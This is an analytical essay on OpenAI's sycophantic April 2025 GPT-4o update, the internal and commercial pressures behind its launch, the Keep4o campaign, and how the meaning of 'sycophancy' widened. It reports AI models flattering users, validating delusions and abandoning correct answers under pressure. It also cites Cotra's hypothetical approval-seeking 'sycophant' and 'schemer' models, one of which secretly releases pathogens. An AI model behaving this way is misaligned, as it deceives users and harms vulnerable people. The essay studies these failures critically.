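This account is strong evidence that OpenAI cared about return visits, since the head of ChatGPT confirmed it himself, but weaker evidence that flattery caused the returns. HH differed from the other candidates in several ways, and people might have come back because it was better at coding or remembered more about them. Flattery probably contributed, as the experiments with sycophantic models suggest. OpenAI could probably separate the causes by comparing how often each candidate flattered people with how often people returned to it, but it has not published such a comparison.

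It is also unclear how much the return figures counted in the decision. "Performance metrics" could include the intelligence tests, users' preferences between answers and the return rate, and HH did well on all of them. If users had preferred HH's answers but not returned more often, OpenAI might still have launched it.

Choosing a model this way can favour flattery even if nobody wants it to. An essay published later in 2025, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, compares A/B testing to evolution. Changes to a chatbot often have unplanned side effects. If a company keeps only the changes that bring users back, some of them will work by making the chatbot agree more, and these add up over many updates. According to the essay, though, the effect so far has probably been small, because each test yields only one bit of information, whether or not to launch.

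HH's case was a little different because OpenAI was choosing among several candidates. If there were five and their return rates varied at random, the best would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the mean). Choosing the best one would have a modest effect, and it could only select a trait that one of the candidates already had.

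Training shapes a model's behavior much more than choosing among finished candidates does. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI had users compare slightly different answers millions of times and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. User approval therefore shaped all the candidates, and return visits helped OpenAI choose HH, the one it launched. The safety writers better explain how HH came to flatter people. The commercial criticism is mostly about why OpenAI preferred HH to the other candidates and launched it despite the objections.

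### Two accounts of the testers' warning

OpenAI and the employees agree that users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts, and both use the word "off" for how the model felt. But they differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem before launch. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". The employees said a team had already identified the problem as sycophancy and set up a channel to discuss it.

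By "flagged," OpenAI may have meant that nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy. In that case there is no conflict, because the testers could have noticed it without being asked. But OpenAI then explained the omission by saying that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, which more naturally suggests that they had not reported sycophancy. Both accounts could still be true if the team opened the channel after testing had ended, or if it discussed sycophancy there but left the word out of its formal verdict. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel before the launch decision in their story but do not give its date.

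Managers can easily dismiss a feeling that a model is "slightly off", and OpenAI called the testers' warnings "subjective". A complaint that the model praises people extravagantly and keeps prolonging conversations is harder to dismiss, because it is much more specific and describes behaviour that the company's own rules prohibited.

OpenAI also left out the return rate when it explained why it had launched this model. It said only that the people who tried the model had liked it, which most readers would take to mean ratings, although its general description of A/B tests listed "usage patterns" among the things it measures. According to the employees, users were also coming back more often, which is the part that bears on the accusation of commercial motives.

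### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". She said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals".

This answer is reasonable up to a point, since a chatbot that nobody used twice would probably not be much good, but the return rate doesn't distinguish between reasons for coming back. A programmer who asks ChatGPT for help with bugs every morning counts the same as someone who returns every morning to be told they are a prophet. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* lists several ways a chatbot could keep people without helping them, such as adding a follow-up question to a complete answer, avoiding the words "I don't know", or encouraging users to become attached to it.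 It proposes testing models for these habits directly.

OpenAI's own research should also have made it cautious. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used it daily. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Either way, OpenAI could not assume that its most frequent users were benefiting most.

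OpenAI's defence also rests on how quickly it acted. By its own account, it monitored use of the new model for two days, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, changed the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday. If OpenAI had wanted a flattering chatbot to keep people hooked, it would have had good reason to keep this one, or at least to delay the rollback.

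The quick withdrawal is decent evidence that OpenAI did not want this much flattery. It is weaker evidence about the launch decision, which the company made before the public began mocking the model. The return rate over that weekend is missing. If people were still coming back to HH more often while social media mocked it, OpenAI gave up a measurable gain to do the right thing. If the rate was falling, the company's interests happened to match its users' interests, and the quick withdrawal is much weaker evidence.

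### Growth after the rollback

Critics also point to what OpenAI did later in 2025. By October it had replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less. Turley then declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who could see OpenAI's Slack. He told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

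The code red was less dramatic than it sounds. Fox Business' *OpenAI's Sam Altman issues 'code red' to bolster ChatGPT's quality* explains that OpenAI grades urgent projects yellow, orange or red. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used code reds before to focus staff on one task.

The 5% goal is also ambiguous. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If a quarter of them, or 200 million, used it on any given day, OpenAI could reach 210 million by attracting 40 million new weekly users with the same habits, or by getting its existing users to go from 1.75 days a week to about 1.84. Almost any consumer business would be pleased with either. The memo is awkward for OpenAI because Turley, in explaining the urgency, treated a colder reception for a safer model as a problem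 to solve.

In a December 2025 memo, Altman declared a code red over competition from Google and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", as Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Those signals include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of this data and could now enjoy the benefits, and internal dashboards showed that using the data had significantly increased engagement. To Vima reports that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

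Together, the two memos show that OpenAI's leaders knew by the end of the year that user feedback had produced both the flattery and the growth, and chose to use more of it. Whether that choice was reckless depends on how good the new safeguards were. Neither memo shows why OpenAI launched HH in April.

### Negligence, trade-off or intent

The commercial charge comes in milder and harsher forms, and they differ mainly in what the people who approved HH knew and wanted.

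| Explanation | What the people who approved HH knew or wanted | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | They did not know that it flattered people, but could easily have found out | Launch records that never mention sycophancy, and a Slack channel that no decision-maker read |
| Trade-off | They knew, and accepted the flattery for the sake of other gains | Launch records that weigh the flattery against the user figures |
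| Intent | They wanted the flattery because it brought people back | An instruction or experiment that increased flattery in order to raise return visits |

So far there is little evidence that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. None of the employees in the Times investigation described anyone asking for a more flattering model, and the reporters wrote that OpenAI destabilised some users "inadvertently". Retellings have sometimes been less careful. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that OpenAI optimised the chatbot "specifically to boost interaction rates", though it also calls the harm to users unintentional. The Times reported that the changes raised usage and that OpenAI valued usage, but it did not establish that OpenAI made the model flattering in order to raise usage.

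Negligence is easier to argue because OpenAI had several warnings. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar". But the company's misuse investigators were looking for problems like fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

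Some of the warnings dated back to 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff were then arguing about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create AI friends and whose users could become deeply dependent on them. Krueger later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was talking about chatbots in general, so her remark is evidence of what some staff understood, not of what anyone knew about HH.

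Georgetown Law also lists safety cutbacks. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable future AI. Nearly half of the company's researchers on the safety of such systems reportedly left in the following months. In April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing HH, OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before a launch. These cutbacks are suggestive, but it is not clear that more of the same safety work would have caught the problem. Those researchers mostly worried about catastrophes, and the Model Behavior team, whose job did cover this kind of problem, raised concerns but was overruled.

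OpenAI's own description of the decision reads most like a trade-off. It wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold the update, despite good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". So the people in charge knew about an objection and weighed it against the test results, but it is unclear whether they knew what the objection was about. If they had heard only that the model felt slightly off, they were careless not to ask why. If they had seen the discussion of sycophancy on Slack, they knowingly released a model that broke the company's own rules.

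Company records could settle this. The Georgetown brief contains questions about who authorised the release, how HH scored against earlier models, what threshold it had to meet, and which internal reports had mentioned sycophancy or excessive agreement. The date of the first message in the Slack channel and a list of who had joined it by 24 April would answer a lot on their own. In June 2026 a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities, and the company promised to "engage constructively" with them, according to *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026).

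## The users who wanted the warmer model back

When OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in August 2025, thousands of users demanded it back, and some wrote as if a friend had died. Their campaign became known as Keep4o, after the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI had rolled back the April update more than three months earlier, so these users were defending the version of GPT-4o that it kept running afterward. They said it was warmer than the model that replaced it.

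### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed eight older models from ChatGPT the same day. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Once an account had GPT-5, the older models disappeared, and existing conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI wanted to replace its confusing menu of models with GPT-5, which automatically chose a suitable model for each question. GPT-4o stayed available through the API, the interface that software developers pay to use.

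Some subscribers said they had cancelled in protest, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Altman maintained that GPT-5 was built to surpass GPT-4o in every respect, but gave way within a day. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reported that on 8 August he promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman wrote that if OpenAI ever retired it, "we will give plenty of notice". Free users stayed on GPT-5.

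Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for work "was a mistake". He also said that many people used ChatGPT as "a sort of therapist or life coach", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

In September OpenAI began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this on 27 September (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). People who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could now lose it in the middle of the conversations they most wanted it for.

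On 14 October Altman promised a new version of ChatGPT whose personality could be more like "what people liked about 4o". In the post, which Global Nerdy reproduced, he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which had made it less enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. He added that ChatGPT would act like a friend "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". The post also promised erotic content for adults, which dominated the headlines, including that of SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025). In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer by default.

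On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It also said that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that most people now used GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring GPT-4o, the company said, would let it concentrate on the models most people used. Users had fifteen days' notice, whereas OpenAI had given paying users three months to adjust when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.

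The figure of 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o each day is less informative than it looks. OpenAI did not say whether this counted everyone or only paying users, and free users could not choose GPT-4o. If it counted everyone and, say, 5% of users paid, about 2% of paying users were choosing GPT-4o each day. A daily count also misses most people who used GPT-4o once a week. If 200 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be 200,000 people. Still, as OpenAI said, nearly everyone had moved on, whether they preferred the newer models or took the default.

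The campaign continued after the retirement. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some users had set up their own version of GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI planned to switch off the oldest API version on 23 October 2026, and GPT-4o is due to leave the API altogether on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

### The case for GPT-4o

Some users had turned to GPT-4o for company during a bad time. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said the model had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Users like this valued GPT-4o because it calmed them, not for its test scores, and OpenAI removed it overnight.

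Others used GPT-4o for creative work. A Reddit commenter whom Willison quotes accepted that GPT-5 was stronger at coding and complex reasoning, but relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay", and said the change affected their ability to work. Willison, who mostly uses ChatGPT for research and coding, said he would not know how to test emotional nuance. OpenAI may have had a similar difficulty, since it is much easier to show that a model has improved at mathematics than that it is still a good creative collaborator.

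Users could object to losing GPT-4o because it disrupted their work, even if they felt no attachment to the model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected posts from X during the protest, including one in which a creative professional called the loss without notice "a huge blow to business". People had spent months learning how GPT-4o responded to different instructions, and even a more capable model could make that knowledge useless. Another subscriber, whose complaint appears in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, and lost that setup in a day.

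Some also argued that users should be able to choose. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. An adult may know that a chatbot is inclined to be nice and prefer it anyway, as people sometimes prefer an encouraging friend to a blunt one. OpenAI accepted much of this argument when it announced the retirement, and wrote of "treating adults like adults".

Removing GPT-4o could itself do harm. Days before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, thought ChatGPT should be more careful, but that suddenly losing a source of life advice could be hard on people who already relied on it. If OpenAI believed some users were dependent on GPT-4o, it had an especially good reason to warn them before removing it.

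The right to choose among a company's products does not oblige the company to keep offering any of them forever. A more recent proposal partly meets this objection. In October 2026, a supporter called BlueBeba asked OpenAI to publish the trained model's weights without its training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI would then not have to keep running the model. But it could never withdraw the model or move a user in distress to a safer one, so a company facing lawsuits over GPT-4o would find this request hard to grant.

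### What the posts show

Lai collected all 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, and two researchers sorted them by hand. They found emotional attachment to GPT-4o in 402 posts (27%) and practical dependence on it in 192 (13%). Both appeared in 93 posts (6.3%), almost half of those showing practical dependence, so many users evidently did not separate a useful tool from a companion. More than half of the posts fitted none of the researchers' categories.

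Lai also argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also made claims about rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. This fits Lai's explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the number of posts is small and saying a change was "forced" is already close to making an argument about rights.

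Wu's August 2026 study covers much more of the campaign, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. The AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify by theme. The largest theme was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company (15.3%), just ahead of users' experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Another 9.7% discussed user rights and the governance of AI, and only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives to the model. Wu could not assign 22.8% to any theme.

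About 40% of the classified posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
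| Personal help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

These figures are provisional. Wu has checked the sorting of reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder, but has not yet checked the sorting of themes or demands.

The people in both studies had chosen to join a campaign. Anyone who was happy with GPT-5, or had not noticed the change, had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each, so a few committed people wrote much of the material. Lai also notes that public posts are partly performance, and writers may have exaggerated their grief. The percentages describe what campaigners wrote about, not how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o.

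The unhappiness extended beyond the hashtag. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,000 Reddit posts about chatbots. Around the release of GPT-5, the share of positive posts about OpenAI's models fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative ones rose by 10.3, the worst result for any OpenAI release they examined. People complained about losing GPT-4o, but also about broken coding workflows and answers that seemed worse. Many of these complaints subsided after GPT-5.1 came out. Reddit users are probably more technical than most people who use ChatGPT, and some were simply annoyed by a bad launch.

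Reddit users also disagreed about whether sycophancy was a fault. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Using word lists, they estimated that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% was negative. Word lists are a crude way to tell approval from sarcasm, so it's safer to conclude only that both views were common. Some users saw the behaviour as friendliness, or as emotional support while they dealt with trauma or isolation. A few compared it to the therapist Carl Rogers's principle of accepting clients unconditionally.

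Users had several theories about why ChatGPT behaved this way. Some blamed training on human ratings, and others thought the model had learned from a society that prefers pleasantness to facts. Many thought OpenAI had done it deliberately to keep people engaged, and one pointed to the old system prompt about matching the user's vibe. Others blamed users, saying the model reflected their own need for approval. The ratings theory was close to OpenAI's explanation of the April update. People's memories of particular versions were unreliable. One commenter thought the April version of GPT-4o had been objective and the later ones sycophantic, which is nearly the reverse of what OpenAI reported.

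### Is the attachment a sign of harm?

John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, understood why people were angry about their broken workflows but thought it unreasonable to expect old models to stay available forever. He had much less patience with people who called GPT-4o their partner or their soul. He found its flattery "transparently phony", compared these users with lonely people addicted to video games, and concluded, "These people need help". An OpenAI technical employee known as Roon went further in November 2025, writing of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon". Wu records the post, which was later deleted.

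A better argument behind these remarks is that if training on users' approval taught GPT-4o to please people, users would feel affection for it whether or not the conversations were good for them. A user's sincere statement that GPT-4o helped would then be weak evidence that it did.

One campaigner wrote on X that their persistence was "not stubbornness, not delusion, and not an illness", which 量子位 quoted in Chinese. Wu found 3,563 posts objecting to dismissive treatment of campaigners, 13% of all posts that made a demand. Some objected to being called addicted or delusional, and others to claims that the campaign consisted of fake accounts.

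They have a point, because people also became attached to models that had no flattery scandal. In August 2025, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3, a retired Anthropic model, according to Platformer. Some of that was surely a joke, since the evening ended with a ritual to resurrect the model, but one mourner credited it with shaping who they were. One of the saddest comments Gruber quotes, from a user who had lost their "only friend", was about GPT-4.5, not GPT-4o. A distinctive voice and months of conversation may be enough to create an attachment, so an attachment alone does not show that flattery caused it, or that it did any damage.

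Users can tell whether a conversation calmed them down enough to sleep. They are much worse at telling whether it gave them a fair picture of a quarrel with their sister, because an answer that unfairly takes their side will feel fair. The critics' argument is therefore strong on questions like the quarrel but weak on questions like sleep, and it doesn't justify diagnosing strangers from their posts.

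### Warmth, agreement and flattery

Much of this argument treats warmth, agreement and flattery as the same thing. Warmth is a friendly manner that pays attention to how the user feels. Agreement is taking the user's side on a question. Flattery is praise beyond what the person or their work deserves. A chatbot can be warm without agreeing or flattering. If someone's plan for a café has a fatal flaw, it could answer, "I can see how much you want this, but the rent alone would sink it."

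Keep4o users said they mostly missed the model's warmth and familiarity. They wrote about its voice, rhythm, comfort and continuity, and hardly anyone asked for undeserved praise. But people rarely recognise flattery that works on them. Feeling understood was also the main appeal of the sycophantic AI that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, so users who miss that feeling may partly be missing a chatbot that took their side. Some Reddit users in the sycophancy study defended this behaviour. When others criticised ChatGPT for never challenging a woman going through a divorce, one replied that this seemed to be what she needed.

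Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested users' complaint that newer models were less empathetic than GPT-4o. They sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotional scenarios, including grief, job loss and loneliness, and had an AI judge score 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores out of 10 were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference small enough to be chance. They conclude that the complaint is not supported. The models differed more in how they handled crises and risky requests for advice.

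That conclusion is too strong. The researchers told all three models to "be warm", which could easily have hidden a difference in their natural manner. They tested the small version of GPT-5 through the API, not the ChatGPT people were complaining about. No human rated the replies, and one of the researchers founded the company that makes the scoring tool. An empathy score also might not capture what users meant by a "spark". The study is decent evidence that newer models can sound just as caring when instructed to, but it doesn't show that users imagined the change.

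*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that created four assistants by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. The "objective" assistant judged claims on their merits but stayed respectful, two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the last had no special instructions. The researchers repeatedly challenged each assistant's answers to factual questions. The objective assistant ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test without any pressure, so the difference came from giving in to the challenges.

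Then 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the assistants, and another 198 used one to improve their emails. In the discussions, people rated the objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with the objective assistant than with any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The emails were about equally good whichever assistant people used.

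This supports the critics' suspicion that people rate a chatbot lower for being independent. But the two sycophantic assistants did not score significantly better than the ordinary one, a result that fits the public's dislike of the April update better than OpenAI's A/B test did. The ordinary assistant was already quite agreeable, though. On one test where 50% would be neutral, it sided with users' stated opinions 72% of the time.

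Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed warmth and agreement together, so they can't tell which one people missed in the objective assistant. A better test would add an assistant that was very warm but still willing to disagree. If people liked it as much as the sycophantic ones, companies could give Keep4o users most of what they asked for without the dishonesty. If not, many of those users probably wanted agreement more than they realised.

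In its response, OpenAI assumed that warmth could be adjusted separately. It had promised more control over ChatGPT's personality after the April rollback, and it later offered preset styles called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI renamed Listener "Friendly" and Robot "Efficient", added Professional, Candid and Quirky, and began testing controls for how warm or concise the answers were and how many emojis they used. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo repeated the company's April point about a single default and said the presets changed the style of the answers but not the model's abilities.

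OpenAI's own demonstration of the warmer style shows how hard it is to separate warmth from sycophancy. A user has spilled coffee before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answered that most people "probably" did not, and explained that people overestimate how much others notice their mishaps. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered, "Hey — no, they didn't", though it had no information about what the colleagues thought, and later called the user's recovery from the spill "resilience". GPT-5 had also been kind and had called the user competent, but the warmer answer was more certain and gave more praise. The difference is harmless when the subject is spilled coffee, but it would matter if the user asked whether they had been right to stop speaking to their brother.

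A preset also can't replace a particular companion. One user in Lai's study, who had named their chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." People who settled for the warmer GPT-5.1 soon had to switch models again, because OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

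## What "sycophancy" came to mean in public

People who argued about GPT-4o often meant different things by "sycophancy". Researchers had mostly used the word for a model that adapts its answers to views the user has stated. After the rollback, journalists, comedians and state officials used it for gushing praise, for encouraging delusions, and eventually for almost any design that keeps people talking to a chatbot. This matters for judging OpenAI, because a company can truthfully report less sycophancy in one sense when its chatbot has not improved in another.

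### The word before the rollback

In ancient Athens a *sukophantēs* was someone who made false accusations for personal gain. The word joins the Greek for "fig" and "show", and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) links it to Athenian rules on fig exports. In English "sycophancy" came to mean servile flattery, and Merriam-Webster dates its first known use to 1637. In both senses, a sycophant is a person with something to gain.

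The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, kept that idea of motive when she applied the word to AI. She imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are "saints" who really want to help, some are "schemers" with plans of their own, and some are "sycophants" who will do whatever makes the child happy for now. The child can't tell them apart, and Cotra thought that people training very capable models might be in the same position. Her sycophant models would "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval". She was warning about future systems that cheat, which had little to do with compliments. In one example, a model secretly releases pathogens so that it can win approval by quickly developing the cure.

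In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave the word a narrower, measurable meaning. In their tests an invented user described themselves, for instance as a 38-year-old PhD candidate at MIT, and asked a question about politics, philosophy or language research. A model counted as sycophantic if it chose the answer such a person would prefer. Larger models did so more often, and training on human feedback did not reduce this tendency.

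These questions had no correct answers, so *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) added some that did. For example, a supposed mathematics professor told the model he agreed that 1 + 1 = 956446. Google's models nearly always rejected such sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user claimed to agree with them. In preliminary trials, the researchers found no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT, possibly because of its extra training or hidden instructions.

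Most later researchers use the definition from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023): responses that "match user beliefs over truthful ones". The paper reports this behaviour in all five AI assistants tested. Some of the tests involved feedback on writing, so the research meaning was already starting to include praise.

OpenAI's rules changed in the same way. In the May 2024 Model Spec, OpenAI told the assistant not to say yes to everything "like a sycophant". In a section added in February 2025, headed "Don't be sycophantic", it told the model not to change its stance just to agree with the user, and not to be a "sponge that doles out praise". So two months before the April update, OpenAI was already using the word for both agreement and flattery.

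### From technical term to common insult

The word "sycophancy" began to reach general readers slightly before the rollback. Crouse (2025) published *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* on the technology news site eWeek on 22 April 2025, two days before OpenAI began releasing the April update. She wrote about complaints that the March version fawned on people, and explained that "sycophancy" was in this case "a technical term".

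After the April update made the news, many headlines used plainer words such as "suck-up" and "annoying", although the BBC used "sycophantic". Explainers followed in the summer. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) defined the word as adjusting responses to fit users' views, which is close to the research sense, but its main example was a chatbot telling people how smart and wonderful they were. Readers could easily conclude that flattering users and adjusting to their views were the same thing.

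"Glazing", the slang word Altman had used, made Collins Dictionary's shortlist for 2025 word of the year. Stuff's *Slop, vibe coding and glazing* (2025) gives the definition as "to praise or flatter excessively, often undeservedly". Some explainers treat "sycophancy" and "glazing" as synonyms, but a chatbot that abandons a correct date because the user objects is sycophantic in the research sense without flattering the user. Collins presented "calling out glazing" as part of a search for authenticity, not as a reaction to chatbots, in text that a German translation-industry site reprinted in *Collins Dictionary kürt „vibe coding“ zum britischen Wort des Jahres 2025* (2025).

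The *South Park* episode "Sickofancy" aired on 20 August 2025. In it Randy Marsh, whose marijuana farm is failing, asks ChatGPT for help and talks to it in bed while it praises everything he suggests. According to BroBible's *The Brutal Depiction Of ChatGPT On 'South Park'* (2025), his wife Sharon eventually starts talking like ChatGPT to get his attention back. TheWrap's *'South Park': Tim Cook and More Oligarchs Suck Up to Trump* (2025) describes the other half of the joke, in which technology executives bring gifts to the president. The executives are sycophants in the older sense of flattering someone to gain favours, while the chatbot is one in the newer sense of praising whatever its user says. The title's pun depends on viewers recognising the word "sycophancy". BroBible suggested that the episode had changed how people use ChatGPT, though viewers' reactions are weak evidence of that.

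It is hard to measure how far the word spread. The best evidence is a Google Trends chart in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers with a survey of 106 experts. Worldwide searches for "sycophancy" had their largest spikes in 2025 and 2026. Academic interest began rising earlier, in 2024. The paper doesn't include monthly figures, so readers can't precisely compare searches before and after the rollback. Google Trends also shows relative interest rather than numbers of searches, and some people may have looked the word up because of politics.

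Dictionary.com and Merriam-Webster give example sentences for *sycophancy*, but not the number of people who looked the word up. Most of Dictionary.com's 2026 examples are about chatbots, while Merriam-Webster's recent examples include one from the *Atlantic* about incompetent people rising through flattery. Thesaurus.com's entry for *sycophant* quotes an April 2026 Slate description of an "organic Instagram and TikTok movement" about ChatGPT being a sycophant. No news count or poll seems to compare the months before and after the rollback.

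### How officials widened the meaning

OpenAI began to broaden the meaning of "sycophancy" in its second post, which listed faults beyond flattery, such as fuelling anger. Lawyers and officials soon added these faults to the definition.

In July 2025 the former government technologists writing for Georgetown Law combined several existing phrases into a definition of sycophancy. They took the single-minded pursuit of human approval from Cotra, who was writing about hypothetical future systems, and applied it to ChatGPT. They added that a model may exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" and finished with OpenAI's description of the April update as "overly flattering or agreeable". They also worried that sycophancy could make AI agents so loyal that they would break the law for their users, which is closer to obedience than to flattery.

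On 9 December 2025 state attorneys general (2025) sent a letter about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) reports 42 signatories. Their definition of sycophancy closely follows Georgetown's and adds OpenAI's list from 2 May almost word for word, including the ending, "in ways that were not intended". That phrase was part of an apology in OpenAI's post, but it is odd in a definition, since officials would presumably worry more about a company that fuelled anger on purpose. The law firm Fox Rothschild repeated the shorter part of the definition in *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025).

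The letter separately defines "delusional output" as output that is false or likely to mislead, including output in which a chatbot passes itself off as human. An invented court case and a chatbot's claim to be blushing both qualify, whether or not the user has a delusion. The officials treated sycophantic and delusional outputs as "dark patterns", along with manipulating users to stay longer, and warned that companies could be liable for them. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safeguards that included testing for such outputs before release, recalling products whose dangerous outputs they could not stop, and notifying users who had been exposed to harmful ones.

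Some lawmakers later defined sycophancy by its effects. According to Ye and colleagues, a California bill on companion chatbots, SB 1119, covers "excessively sycophantic" behaviour that is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". A bill in New York uses similar language. One advantage of this approach is that a company could not escape the rule by inventing a new kind of flattery. But the rule could also cover behaviour that is not sycophantic in any ordinary sense. For example, a chatbot that told a lonely teenager it would be hurt if they logged off might impair their choice without agreeing with or praising them. Ye and colleagues object that the bills do not specify which behaviours cause the impairment, which a regulator would need to know.

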